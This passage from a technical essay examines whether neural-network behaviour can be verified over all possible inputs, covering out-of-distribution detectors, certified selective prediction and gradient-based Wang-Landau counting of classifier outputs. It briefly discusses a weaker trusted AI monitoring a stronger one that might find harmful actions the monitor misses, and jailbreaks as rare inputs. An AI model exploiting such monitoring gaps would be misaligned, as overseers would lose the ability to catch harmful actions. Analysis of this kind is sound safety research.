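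This argument has less force against a property that holds for every input. Nobody can list in advance the 10^13 inputs that will arrive, and the people who send them don't choose at random. Wu and Hilton observe that inputs which are very rare in training can become much more likely once someone looks for them. Their example is jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. A property that holds for every input also holds for jailbreaks that nobody has invented yet.

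The objection is still right that an attempted proof can fail for a reason of no practical importance, because the network may violate the property only on some pattern of static that no one would ever send. The Alignment Research Center makes a similar concession about random inputs. Uniform sampling always has some chance of producing a catastrophic input if one exists, but such inputs may be highly unrealistic. The center still thinks that making catastrophes rarer on random inputs might make them rarer in practice, though it offers no evidence for this.

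### Inputs with no right answer

The worst-case result assumes a loss for every input, but most inputs have no right answer from which to define one. For example, any digit that a classifier outputs for static is in some sense wrong.

One reply is that we can judge whether an output is harmful without knowing the right answer. No one knows the ideal response to a page of random characters, but instructions for a doomsday device would clearly be a bad one. The Alignment Research Center therefore defines catastrophe using a detector, a second program that takes the suggested action as input and returns 1 if it would cause large-scale harm. Every input to the model then has a well-defined result, even if the input is nonsensical.

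This reply is only as good as the detector, and the center says it does not know how to build one with the necessary properties. Its default plan is for a weaker, trusted AI system to examine the stronger one's actions. The stronger system might find a harmful action that the weaker one cannot recognise. The weaker system might also raise false alarms, and if these outnumber real catastrophes, the estimate cannot separate harmful models from harmless ones.

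A badly chosen property can also do harm. Jacobsen examined a rule that requires the same answer for every image near a training image, and a network can give wrong answers because it obeys that rule everywhere.

Another reply is to ask people for a graded judgement. When Liu and colleagues extended their method to language models, they sampled inputs at different output values and had people score each one from 0 to 1. For GPT-2, people scored how understandable the text was, which they can do even for gibberish. But people can score only a small sample, and they struggle to score much of the input space. Liu and colleagues found that the smaller GPT-2 model's most predictable texts repeated the same words, while its least predictable ones were hard to understand. They asked for scores only in a range between these extremes.

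### Why should every input count equally?

Liu and colleagues argue for weighting all possible inputs equally because, in an open world "without any prior knowledge of the samples", all of them should appear equally. They appeal to the principle of equal a priori probabilities from statistical physics, which treats every accessible state of an isolated system as equally likely.

Physicists can check that principle against measurements of real gases. The claim about a network's inputs has no such support, and equal weights are not as neutral as they appear. If every 28 by 28 greyscale image is equally likely, the 784 grey levels are independent, and more than 99.9999% of images have an average brightness between 114 and 141 on the scale from 0 to 255. Handwritten digits are mostly black, so their average brightness is below this range. The uniform distribution therefore predicts with near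 certainty that no handwritten digit will ever arrive, and having no knowledge of the inputs does not seem to justify that prediction.

For text, the weights also depend on how a model's designers chose to split text into tokens. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and the Llama models that Liu and colleagues tested have one of 32,000. If a word is one token for GPT-2 but two for Llama, it appears at a given place in a random token sequence about once in 50,000 times for GPT-2 and once in a billion for Llama. Giving every token sequence equal weight therefore weights texts differently for different models.

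A better defence of the uniform distribution uses the ratio L. The probabilities in any reference distribution add up to 1, so at least one input has a probability of 1/|X| or less. If Q puts all its probability on that input, L is at least |X|. With the uniform distribution, L is never more than |X|, so no other choice has a smaller worst case. An analyst who knows nothing about Q could reasonably prefer it for that reason. But for the MNIST images this worst-case L is still 10^1888, which is too large to give a useful limit.

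In practice, researchers from the same group have moved away from the whole input space. *Model-diff* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for comparing two language models, and starts from the familiar worry that users can input anything. But it uses only sequences to which a model gives a low negative log-likelihood, meaning the model finds them fairly predictable, because most possible sequences consist of random tokens and don't help the analysis. Within a chosen range of negative log-likelihoods, every sequence still gets the same weight.

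This is a sensible choice for comparing models on readable text, and there are far more readable sequences than any benchmark contains. Liu and colleagues also note that their analysis works for other input spaces. But the restricted range no longer covers all inputs, which was the distinctive feature of the original argument. A jailbreak that contains odd strings of characters, or a token that the model hardly met in training, is likely to be hard for the model to predict and so to fall outside the chosen range. Once an analyst leaves out inputs as unrealistic, the result depends on a judgement about what is realistic, as it does with an ordinary test set.

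### A distribution over inputs is not a forecast

Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) raise a more general objection in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. Writing down a probability distribution over all possible inputs to a language model does not establish that future conversations in open-ended use will follow it. What users type depends on their own choices, the model's replies, the interface design and the work they are trying to do, and past conversations alone cannot identify that process. A claim such as "this model fails with probability 10^−9" therefore needs evidence that connects the distribution to the intended use.

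The objection applies to any count or reference probability presented as a failure rate. It applies just as much to benchmark averages, as Mukundan and colleagues themselves say, so it is no reason to go back to the test score. It does not apply to a reference probability used only as an alarm, or to a property that holds for every input, since such a property requires no assumption about which inputs will arrive.

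Even a complete account of a network's behaviour would miss some failures, because they depend partly on what people do before and after the network runs. In an experiment by Bean and colleagues, 1,298 people worked through ten medical scenarios. Those who had help from a language model identified the relevant conditions less accurately than a control group that used their usual resources, although the models did well when tested alone. Some participants gave the model incomplete information, and some did not follow its good advice.

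Mukundan and colleagues still see ways to get evidence about use. In a bounded workflow, an analyst may be able to defend a particular distribution. For other workflows, they recommend testing plausible scenarios, which supports narrower claims, and stating explicitly which tasks, users, languages, tools and model versions those claims cover.

### Which uses need it

The argument depends mainly on the premise about Q, that any input in X could arrive, and arrive often enough to matter. This is realistic when strangers choose the inputs and some of them want the system to fail, or when an agent's own actions lead it into situations that nobody planned.

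An open Q alone does not justify requiring a guarantee over all inputs. Senders adapt to a spam filter every day, but a missed message does little harm, and the filter's owner can measure the error rate each week and retrain. A guarantee over all possible messages would be excessive. The requirement makes sense only if there is also some output so harmful that it must never occur, or must occur with at most a tiny probability, and if someone can specify that output without knowing the right answer to every input. The system then needs a property that holds for every input it can receive, but the complete mapping and a uniform count are unnecessary.

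Many failures are not catastrophes under the Alignment Research Center's definition, which classes the destruction of all life on Earth as catastrophic but a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian as undesirable. For undesirable events, a sufficiently low rate is an acceptable goal. Developers can estimate that rate by testing the car on the roads and in the weather where it will drive, provided they have good evidence that the tests represent those conditions.

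The demand is also too strong when the user controls the inputs. Mukundan and colleagues give the example of a system that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The disease has a clinical definition and visible signs, and a clinic can compare the system's answers with those of specialists. The clinic still has to check whether its cameras and patients resemble those in the original study, but it takes the photographs itself, so it can collect a few thousand and measure the error rate directly. The network's behaviour on other kinds of input, such as static or a picture of a shoe, does not affect those patients.

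## Could the system refuse unfamiliar inputs instead?

Unlike the eye clinic, some developers cannot choose their inputs, but they may still be able to keep unfamiliar ones away from the network. This sounds much easier than studying every possible input. They can use a detector, a program that checks each input and sends suspicious ones to a person, or limit where and when people use the system.

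### Scoring an input

Most detectors compute a score for each input and refuse the input if its score falls on the wrong side of a threshold. The simplest score is the network's own confidence, known in this field as the maximum softmax probability (MSP):

$$\text{MSP}(x) = \max_k \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_r e^{f_r(x)}}.$$

The detector refuses *x* if this value is too low. Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020) explain in *Generalized ODIN* why the value is often too high for unfamiliar inputs. A softmax classifier divides all its probability among the known classes, as if the input had to belong to one of them. Suppose a picture has a 10% chance of showing one of the known classes, including a 9% chance of showing a dog. The classifier then gives "dog" a probability of 0.09/0.10, or 90%, although the picture probably shows none of the known classes.

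The energy score also takes account of how large the logits are:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{f_k(x)}.$$

Here a low value counts as familiar. (The full formula includes a temperature, which equals 1 in this version.)

Suppose a network with three classes outputs logits of 5, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 148.4, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 152.1. The MSP is 148.4/152.1, or 97.6%, and the energy is −log 152.1, or −5.02. Subtracting 4 from every logit gives 1, −3 and −4. The differences between the logits are unchanged, so the MSP is still 97.6%, but the energy rises to −1.02. In general, the logarithm of the MSP equals the largest logit plus the energy, so the MSP loses information about that logit's size.

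*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) gives two example images. One, from the training distribution, had a maximum softmax probability (MSP) of 1.0 and an energy of −11.19. The other, a photograph of a house number unrelated to the task, had an MSP of 0.99 and an energy of −7.11. An energy threshold of −9 separates the two.

Both scores use only the logits, so neither can distinguish a real image from an unrecognisable one with the same logits. The energy score can also fail far from the training data, because in many directions the largest logit of a ReLU network keeps growing as inputs move further away, which lowers the energy and makes them look more familiar. Some detectors therefore compare the network's internal values for an input with those it produces for training images.

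### How well detectors work

Researchers usually test a detector on pictures of classes that were missing from training. A common measure is AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a random familiar picture as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compared about 40 methods and divided the unfamiliar datasets into "near" and "far" groups. For CIFAR-100, the near group shows similar kinds of objects, while the far group contains digits, textures and scenery. The table also includes a detector built on CLIP, from *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026). This detector's figures are for the single datasets named in the table, and the other figures are averages over each group.

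| Familiar data | Detector | AUROC, near | AUROC, far |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | MSP | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| ImageNet | Energy | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| ImageNet | ASH, which simplifies the network's late-layer values first | 78.2% | 95.7% |
| ImageNet | CLIP-based detector of 2026 | 84.2% (NINCO) | 96.7% (Textures) |
| CIFAR-100 | MSP | 80.3% | 77.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | CLIP-based detector of 2026 | 84.2% (CIFAR-10) | 99.97% (MNIST) |

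Similar-looking classes are still difficult. At 84%, the 2026 detector puts a familiar and an unfamiliar picture in the wrong order about one time in six. The gap between near and far on ImageNet is partly a matter of definition, because Zhang and colleagues grouped those datasets by how hard they were for detectors. On CIFAR-100, where they grouped by content, MSP did slightly worse on the far pictures than on the near ones. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) adds an "extreme" group because some detectors still struggle with very different inputs, which people often assume are the easiest to detect.

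A detection method that works well on one network may not work well on another. ASH had the best ImageNet results in Zhang and colleagues' main comparison, which used a ResNet-50. When *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) applied ASH to a Swin transformer, its AUROC averaged 45.4%, worse than guessing.

AUROC also doesn't show how many familiar inputs a detector refuses at a given threshold. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report the share of familiar pictures refused when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones. (Some other papers swap the two groups.) By this measure, the new method in *Vendi Novelty Scores* refuses 15% of ordinary ImageNet pictures when the unfamiliar ones are nature photographs from iNaturalist. The share is 42% for NINCO, a hand-picked set of classes outside ImageNet, and 70% for the hardest set. If 100 of 1,000 pictures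 are like those in NINCO, the detector catches 95 of them but also refuses about 377 of the 900 ordinary ones, so about four out of five refusals are mistakes.

The system may refuse many inputs that the network could have handled. A blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so a detector should accept it. When Zhang and colleagues added altered pictures of familiar classes to the ImageNet test, the near-OOD (out-of-distribution) AUROC of maximum softmax probability (MSP) fell from 76.0% to 60.8%, and most other methods also lost more than ten points. The detectors had been reacting partly to the style of a picture.

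Training a detector on examples of unfamiliar inputs helps mainly when the unfamiliar inputs it meets later are similar. Wang and colleagues found that Outlier Exposure, which trains a detector this way, does best on small benchmarks but struggles on larger ones. They attribute its earlier success largely to overlap between the unfamiliar pictures in training and those in the test. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), a newer benchmark, takes its unfamiliar pictures from ImageNet's validation set, which should make it harder for a detector to succeed by recognising that a picture comes from a different source.

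### Why no detector works for every Q

These results all concern particular unfamiliar datasets. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked whether an algorithm could learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from any source. (They are a different group from the Fang and colleagues who studied CLIP.) The algorithm trains only on examples from P, and the resulting detector then receives a mixture of new inputs from P and inputs from a second distribution. Detection is learnable if, as the training set grows, the error approaches the lowest that any available detector could achieve, at a rate that holds for every pair of distributions under consideration.

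This is impossible without restrictions on the pairs. One reason is that both distributions may produce the same input. Whether a detector should refuse that input depends on how often each distribution produces it, and examples from P contain no information about the other distribution.

Detection can be impossible even when the two distributions never overlap. A perfect detector then exists, which accepts exactly the inputs P can produce, but a finite training set does not reveal which inputs those are. Suppose there are 2N possible inputs, and P produces an unknown half of them while the second distribution produces the rest. A training set of *n* examples identifies at most *n* of the inputs P produces. If *n* is much smaller than N and every possible half is equally likely, the detector can do no better than chance on the other inputs, so it will be wrong about half the time. When N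 is 10^100, collecting more data makes no practical difference.

The extended version of the paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), proves that for fully connected networks and distributions that don't overlap, detection is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images satisfy this condition. But learnability only guarantees success with enough data, which in the example means a training set that covers much of the N familiar inputs.

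Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the requirement by letting the amount of training data depend on the distributions. Detection remains impossible if all we know is that the two don't overlap. It becomes possible under stronger assumptions:

| Assumption about the two distributions | Can a detector be learned? |
|---|---|
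| They never produce the same input | No |
| Their inputs are always more than a known distance τ apart | Yes |
| They never produce the same input, and the density of one of them changes smoothly | Yes |
| They never produce the same input, and P has a density and fills a convex region | Yes, but no fixed amount of data is enough for every such P |

In the second and third cases, a fixed amount of data is enough if the inputs from P also lie within a region of known size.

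The second case allows a simple detector that accepts an input only if it lies within τ of some training example. It refuses every unfamiliar input, because those inputs are more than τ from anything P can produce, including the training examples. Its only mistakes are refusals of familiar inputs that have no training example within τ, and these become rarer as the training set grows.

The amount of data this takes depends on how much of the input space P occupies. An MNIST image can be described by 784 numbers between 0 and 1, so the largest possible distance between two images is $\sqrt{784} = 28$. Suppose τ is a tenth of that, 2.8. Dividing each pixel's range into ten equal parts splits the input space into 10^784 cells. Two images in the same cell are at most 2.8 apart, so one training example covers the whole cell. The detector needs examples only from the cells P occupies, which may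 be a small fraction of the total. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors do reasonably well in practice because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties that the impossibility proofs do not assume.

The theory therefore allows good detectors for some kinds of data, but Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work universally.

### Certifying the answers that remain

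A developer may care less about whether an input is familiar than about whether the answer is right. A selective predictor answers only when a reliability score is high enough, and otherwise abstains. Its precision is the share of its answers that are correct, and its coverage is the share of inputs it answers. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how to certify that the precision is above a target, using labelled examples that did not influence the choice of score.

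As with the error-free test set in the previous section, 29 correct answers in a row certify a precision of at least 90% with 95% confidence, since $0.9^{29}$ is 4.7%. A real predictor makes some errors, so it needs more examples. If its true error rate is 5%, it needs 179 answered examples to have an 80% chance of passing. If the developer wants separate certificates for fifty groups, each group needs 450 examples, or 13,407 if the error rate is 9%.

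Such a certificate is valid only for the distribution it was computed on. Priye and colleagues tested this with requests to a virtual assistant. In the original data, 6.25% of requests were out of scope, meaning that they matched none of the assistant's supported tasks. When the researchers raised this share to 30%, the old policy's precision fell to 75.3%, below its target of 90%.

One remedy is to reweight the labelled examples to match the new mix, so that each out-of-scope request counts 4.8 times as much as before (30/6.25). With the exact proportions, precision recovered to 93.5%, but the system answered only 45.5% of requests. When a second classifier estimated the proportions, the system answered 68.7% of requests, but precision was 86.7%, below the target.

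The exact repair requires examples of out-of-scope requests and knowledge of how common they have become. It protects against a change in the mix of known kinds of input, but we often know too little about Q to apply it.

Priye and colleagues also tested a conditional shift, in which the requests stay the same but some confident answers that used to be right become wrong, so nothing can detect the change from the inputs alone. With a 5% shift, new labels brought precision back to 91.3% at 51.7% coverage. With a 10% shift, no threshold passed the test and the system abstained on every request.

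Monitoring was slow to detect such changes. A monitor that labelled 5% of the traffic detected a 2.5% shift within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time. If each probe is one request, the monitor labels only 100 of the 2,000, and the shift adds just two or three errors to those. By the time the monitor detects the shift, users have already received wrong answers.

### Limiting where the system works

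Engineers can also restrict the conditions of use. They limit a self-driving vehicle, for example, to its operational design domain, the written list of conditions that its safety evidence covers. Lin and colleagues add that extending a safety claim beyond this domain requires more evidence. An aircraft's flight manual similarly limits the speeds, weights and weather in which the crew may fly.

Either the driver or the system must notice when the system leaves its domain. Under the standard levels of driving automation, defined by the engineering body SAE International, the driver has this duty at levels 1 and 2 and must watch the road throughout. At level 3, the system must recognise that it is about to leave the domain and ask the driver to take over. At level 4, it must also be able to reach a safe stop without help. Hodge and colleagues note that recognising the exit is difficult in complex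 environments and requires monitoring while the system runs, for instance with an OOD detector. They also call for a plan for what the system does when the monitor raises an alarm.

A detector of unfamiliar inputs does not necessarily detect departures from the domain. A rare traffic sign can be unfamiliar but inside the domain, and a street just outside the permitted area may look exactly like the streets inside it. In the second case, the camera image cannot show that the car has left the area, but a satellite positioning receiver and a map can.

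### Does the detector raise the same problem?

A detector is also a function on the whole input space X. If we cannot trust a network on inputs nobody has tested, it seems we cannot trust a detector on them either. A third program that checks the detector would have the same problem.

For the learned detectors in the benchmarks, this objection is largely right. Their results are averages over a few chosen datasets, and an attacker who finds an input the detector misses can keep sending it. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Inkawhich and co-authors showing that detectors give attackers another target, and that adversarial attacks can easily defeat existing methods. Scores such as MSP also come from the network they are supposed to check, so an input that makes the network confidently wrong has a high MSP by definition.

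Even so, an imperfect detector is useful when nobody is trying to defeat it. If 2% of inputs are unfamiliar and the detector catches 90% of those, at most 0.2% of all inputs are unfamiliar ones that get through. This calculation requires an estimate of the detector's error rate on the inputs that arrive, not a guarantee over X.

Where a guarantee is necessary, the regress ends once some part of the system is simple enough for people to prove what it does. The detector that accepts only inputs within τ of a training example is simple enough, because it can be a short program that computes distances, which engineers can verify without studying a neural network. They still have to justify the assumption that harmful inputs lie more than τ from every training example.

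A physical limit can do the same job. A network that reads a four-digit keypad has 10,000 possible inputs, so its developers can test every one. A sensor with 5 by 5 black-or-white pixels can produce only the 33.5 million images of the toy case, whatever is in front of it. Such limits can fail too, for example if a wire breaks, but engineers have long experience estimating and guarding against such faults.

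Simple checks are much less useful when the danger lies in what an input means. A short program can guarantee that a chatbot receives only 1,000-character messages of lower-case letters and spaces, but that still allows 27^1000, or about 10^1431, messages. No comparably simple program can recognise which of these are requests for help with a crime.

Even a perfectly verified detector doesn't guarantee what the network does with the inputs the detector accepts. For the 60,000 training images of MNIST and a τ of 2.8, the simple detector accepts at most one in 10^297 possible images and refuses practically all static. That still leaves up to about 10^1590 images. They typically include the adversarial examples that Szegedy and colleagues made by changing training images, since an average change of 0.058 per pixel is a distance of only about 1.6. A guarantee for the whole system would still have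 to cover every image near a training example, but it could ignore the static.

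## Can the outputs over a whole input space be counted?

A classifier's output distribution is the number of images that produce each logit value. Nobody can find it by running the classifier on all 10^1888 images. Physicists face the same difficulty when they count the states of a material, and Liu and colleagues adapted one of the physicists' methods.

A simple model of a magnet is a grid of atoms that each point up or down. A grid of 16 by 16 has 2^256 arrangements, about 10^77, and each arrangement *x* has an energy E(x) that depends on which neighbours point the same way. The density of states is the number of arrangements with a given energy:

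$$g(E) = \text{number of } x \text{ with } E(x) = E.$$

The density of states is useful because many properties of a material depend on its energy and not on the exact arrangement. If we replace the arrangement with an image and the energy with a logit, the density of states divided by |X| is the output distribution. The counts are so large that both fields work with their logarithm, S = ln *g*, which physicists call the entropy. If S is 10 higher at one logit than at another, the first logit has e^10 (about 22,000) times as many images.

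Random images are enough to find the peak of this histogram. By Hoeffding's inequality, 10,000 of them give the share of the input space with a logit above any chosen value to within 1.4 percentage points. But if only one image in 10^800 has a certain logit, random drawing will almost certainly never produce such an image. To count the rare logits, a sampler has to visit them much more often than random drawing would, then correct for the oversampling.

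### Three pixels and four outputs

In 2001, the physicists Fugao Wang and David Landau published a way to count the outputs over a whole input space. A small example is a "network" that takes images of three pixels, each black (0) or white (1), and outputs the number of white pixels.

| Output | Images | Count | Share of random draws | Share with each image weighted by 1/count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
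| 0 | 000 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 100, 010, 001 | 3 | 3/8 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 110, 101, 011 | 3 | 3/8 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 111 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

In the last column, each of the three images with output 2 has a weight of 1/3, so together they weigh as much as the single image with output 3. This raises the top output's share from one in eight to one in four. The gain is much larger for bigger images. With 784 black-or-white pixels, inverse weighting raises the chance of drawing the all-white image from one in 10^236 to one in 785.

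A computer can produce these shares with a random walk. At each step it flips a random pixel and keeps the change with probability

$$\min\left(1, \frac{g(z)}{g(z')}\right),$$

where *z* is the output before the flip and *z*′ the output after it. (*Ising models of deep neural networks* (2022) gives the rule in this form and applies it to a magnet-like model of a network.) From 111, every flip leads to output 2, and the computer keeps it one time in three. From 110, a flip of the black pixel leads to 111, and the computer always keeps it. In the long run the walk spends a quarter of its time at each output.

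The rule requires the counts *g*, which we don't know, so Wang and Landau use running estimates instead. All the estimates start at 1, and after every step the computer multiplies the estimate for the current output by a factor *f* greater than 1, which makes a return to that output less likely. Outputs 1 and 2 have more images, so the walk visits them more often until their estimates are about three times the others. After that, all four outputs get about the same number of visits.

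The computer also keeps a histogram of visits and continues until the histogram is roughly flat. The estimates are still crude at that point, because every visit multiplies one of them by *f*. The computer then makes *f* smaller, for instance by halving ln *f*, resets the visits to zero and continues from the current estimates. *Density of states in neural networks* (2024), which counts a network's possible weight settings rather than its inputs, starts with ln *f* = 1. After ten halvings, a visit changes an estimate by only about 0.1%. The final estimates are in the ratio 1:3:3:1, and since there are eight images in total, the counts are 1, 3, 3 and 1.

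### Using the gradient

Random flips work badly near rare outputs. If 780 of the 784 pixels in the larger example are white, only four of the possible flips raise the output, and the rule rejects more than 99% of the flips that lower it, so the image stays the same in about 99 steps out of 100. The problem can be much worse with a trained network, because a rare logit may require many pixels to form a particular pattern.

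Liu and colleagues therefore use the network's gradient, the rate at which the logit changes with each pixel, to help choose the pixel. The idea comes from Gibbs-With-Gradients, a sampler that Will Grathwohl and co-authors published in 2021. The combined method is called gradient-based Wang-Landau.

1. Divide the logits from −300 to 100 into 400 bins of width 1. Give every bin an estimate of S and a visit count H, both zero, and start from a test image.
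2. Interpolate S between the bins so that it has a slope, S′(z). By the chain rule, a small change in pixel *i* changes −S at the rate −S′(z) ∂z/∂x_i.
3. Propose a new value for one pixel, with a preference for changes that lead to a lower S and therefore to a rarer logit. Call the probability of proposing *x*′ from *x* q(x′ | x).
4. Accept the proposal with probability
$$A = \min\left(1,\; e^{S_x - S_{x'}}\,\frac{q(x \mid x')}{q(x' \mid x)}\right).$$
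5. Add ln *f* to S and 1 to H in the bin where the walk now is, even if it has not moved.
6. Check whether H is flat, meaning that the most and least visited bins differ by less than the average bin. If so, halve ln *f*, reset H to zero, keep S and continue.

The fraction with the two *q*'s in step 4 corrects for the preference in step 3. Suppose that, in the three-pixel example, the computer picks the black pixel of 110 with probability 0.8, but picks each pixel of 111 with probability 1/3. The acceptance probability from 110 to 111 is min(1, 3 × (1/3)/0.8) = 1, and from 111 to 110 it is (1/3) × 0.8/(1/3) = 0.8. If 110 has its intended share of 1/12 and 111 has its share of 1/4, the flow from 110 to 111 is 1/12 × 0.8 × 1 = 1/15, and the flow back is 1/4 × 1/3 × 0.8 = 1/15. These flows are equal, so the shares don't change. Without the correction, the computer would accept the step from 111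 to 110 a third of the time, visit 111 too often and overestimate its count.

The flatness check is a loose one. With an average of 100 visits, a bin with 60 and a bin with 140 both pass.

### Counts for the digit classifiers

Liu and colleagues first tested the sampler on their toy case of 5 by 5 black-or-white images. They made training data by cropping and shrinking MNIST's zeros and ones, and trained a small convolutional network that got 99.7% of the test images right. Then they ran the network on all 2^25 possible images. After normalisation, the sampler's histogram matched the true one almost exactly. Its peak was near a logit of −5 and was so wide that it covered almost the whole range of outputs. This network therefore classifies most possible images as zeros. (Negative logits stand for a zero, positive ones for a one.)

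The main experiment used a convolutional network with 97.8% test accuracy on 28 by 28 images. Its most common logits were around −55, and the number of inputs fell steadily as the logit rose to 18, the highest the sampler reached. Real test images had logits between −20 and 12. If we convert the logits to probabilities in the usual way, the network is more certain about a typical image of static than about any real digit in the test set. It gives the static a probability of about 10^−24 of being a one, and the most clear-cut zero a probability of about 2 × 10^−9.

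According to the February 2023 preprint, logits near −20 were e^2000 times rarer than the most common ones, and logits near 18 were e^5500 times rarer. The second figure is impossible because the whole input space contains 256^784 images, or about e^4347, so no logit that occurs at all can be rarer than the most common one by more than that factor. The estimate for logits near 18 is therefore wrong by a factor of at least e^1150, or about 10^500. This may be because the run had not converged, since the figures come from its fifth iteration. The figure of e^2000 is possible, but it comes from the same run, and nobody has an independent count to compare it with.

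The general shape of the histogram is easier to trust. A few thousand random images would confirm, without any special sampler, that static gets very negative logits. Liu and colleagues make the same claim about a second network in the abstract of their ICML 2023 version, and it could be checked in the same way.

Liu and colleagues collected 200 images from each five-unit range of logits, with 50,000 pixel changes between one image and the next to make them less alike. They inspected hundreds of these images and found no recognisable digits, even where the logits were typical of real digits. If 200 independent images include no digit, the true share of digits is below about 1.5%, at 95% confidence.

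That still allows for a huge number of digit images. A handwritten zero stays easy to read when each pixel changes by up to ten grey levels. Each pixel then has at least 11 possible values, so this one zero has at least 11^784, or about 10^816, readable variants. But if logits near −20 really are e^2000 times rarer than the most common logits, up to 10^1019 images could share such a logit. Even if all 10^816 variants were among them, a sampler drawing from those images would find about one variant in every 10^203 images.

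At higher logits, more of the images had black backgrounds, as real digits do. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network may rely heavily on the background, but say that confirming this would take more rigorous experiments. They also suggest that static gets negative logits because it resembles zeros more than ones. The evidence for this is thin, since the average distance from static was 0.312 for zeros and 0.324 for ones.

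Using the gradient made sampling much faster. The gradient-based sampler reached positive logits within its first iteration, while the original Wang-Landau method, with random pixel changes, covered only the logits from −55 to −53 in 60 million steps over about ten days. A coding mistake is unlikely to explain the difference, because Liu and colleagues had first confirmed that their version of the original method worked on the 16 by 16 magnet.

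Even the faster sampler had trouble with ResNet-18, a deeper network that classified every test image correctly. It found logits from about −220 to −33 and then seemed to hit a cliff. Test images have logits above the cliff, so Liu and colleagues started a separate run for the range from −30 to 20. That run had not converged either, and they draw no conclusions about this network's counts. They also have no proof that the combined method converges, although each of its two parts is guaranteed to converge on its own.

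### From counts to precision and recall

A histogram of logits says nothing about how many images with a given logit really show the right digit. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OMNIINPUT*, add this information by asking people. The sampler collects images from every bin, and people score each one from 0 (not a one at all) to 1 (clearly a one). The average score in a bin is r(z). If the network calls everything with a logit of at least λ a one, then

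$$\text{precision}(\lambda) = \frac{\sum_{z \ge \lambda} r(z)\,g(z)}{\sum_{z \ge \lambda} g(z)}, \qquad \text{recall}(\lambda) \propto \sum_{z \ge \lambda} r(z)\,g(z).$$

Precision is the share of the images the network labels as ones that really are ones. Recall is the share of all ones that the network finds. Nobody knows how many ones the input space contains, so the method gives recall only up to an unknown constant factor. This factor is the same for every network with the same input space, so the recall of two such networks can still be compared.

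Suppose there are only two bins above the threshold, and people look at 50 images from each.

| Bin | Images in the bin | Sampled images that show a one | r(z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits from 5 to 10 | 1,000,000 | 10 of 50 | 0.2 |
| Logits above 10 | 1,000 | 45 of 50 | 0.9 |

More than half of the 100 sampled images show a one, but the precision at a threshold of 5 is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 0.9 \times 1{,}000}{1{,}001{,}000} = \frac{200{,}900}{1{,}001{,}000} \approx 20.1\%.$$

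Raising the threshold to 10 increases the precision to 90% but reduces the number of ones found from 200,900 to 900, a drop of more than 99%.

In the real histograms, neighbouring bins differ by far more than a factor of 1,000. Between logits of −20 and 18, the reported S for the convolutional network falls by about 92 per unit of logit, so each bin has roughly 10^40 times as many images as the next. The lowest bin above the threshold therefore determines the precision almost completely, and errors in the counts hardly matter as long as their order is right. Recall is much more sensitive to such errors, because a count that is wrong by a factor of 10^500, like the one in the preprint, can make the recall wrong by up to the same factor.

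The method gave very different results for networks with similar test scores. The first three networks in the table learned to tell zeros from ones, while the last learned to generate ones.

| Network | Test accuracy | Images with high logits | Result over the input space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 97.87% | Black backgrounds, no readable digits | Precision close to zero |
| Fully connected network | 99.95% | Like a zero with black and white swapped | Probably second best |
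| ResNet trained with added noise | 99.95% | Noisy but readable ones | Probably best |
| ResNet trained to generate ones | Not applicable | Readable ones that look more varied, but with little variation in noise | Good precision, low recall |

Ordinary tests had not ranked the networks consistently. With Japanese characters as the wrong answers, the convolutional network scored slightly higher than the fully connected one (93.9 against 92.0 on a scale from 0 to 100), but with other handwritten characters it scored much lower (79.4 against 90.7). Training with noise seems to have helped the ResNet, but the table has no ordinary ResNet for comparison because the sampler failed to converge when run on one. The same training raised the convolutional network's test accuracy to 99.33% but left its precision over the input space close to zero.

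A precision near zero means that nearly all the possible images the network classifies as a one are meaningless, when every image is counted equally. The network still classifies about 98% of real ones and zeros correctly. The result counts against using a high logit as evidence that an image shows a digit.

For the fully connected network, people had to score only 40 or 50 images per bin before the precision-recall curve hardly changed. But the scores depend on who gives them. Three people who labelled the same images disagreed to varying degrees on every network except the convolutional one, whose images were clearly not digits.

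Liu and colleagues also tried replacing the human raters with an automatic score, the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares features that another network computes for sampled and real images. A lower distance is meant to be better. People gave the noise-trained ResNet's images at a logit of 43 an average score of 0.9, and the convolutional network's images at a logit of 12 a score of 0. The distances were 360 and 346 respectively, so the meaningless images did slightly better on the automatic score. The network that computes the features had not been trained on such images, which is the problem the method was supposed to expose.

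A ResNet that told aeroplanes from cars with 93% accuracy on CIFAR-10 also had almost no precision over its input space. Some of the sampled images seemed to contain shapes, but they were generally uninformative.

### Sampling text

In a first test on text, Liu and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. It reached 91% accuracy on ordinary sentences. The sampler then searched two input spaces, one with 66 tokens per sentence (the maximum in the dataset) and one with 10. The inputs that the model scored as strongly positive were strings of unrelated words and word fragments that included a few terms of praise, such as "dazzling" or "refreshing". People judged almost none of them to be positive sentences.

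The printed examples also suggest that the samples may not be independent. All five 66-token examples have "dazzling" and "textual" side by side at the same position near the start. Independent samples would almost never share such a pair in the same place, so these five probably come from nearby points of one random walk. If so, the roughly 200 sentences per bin may contain much less information than 200 independent ones. The 10-token examples look more varied.

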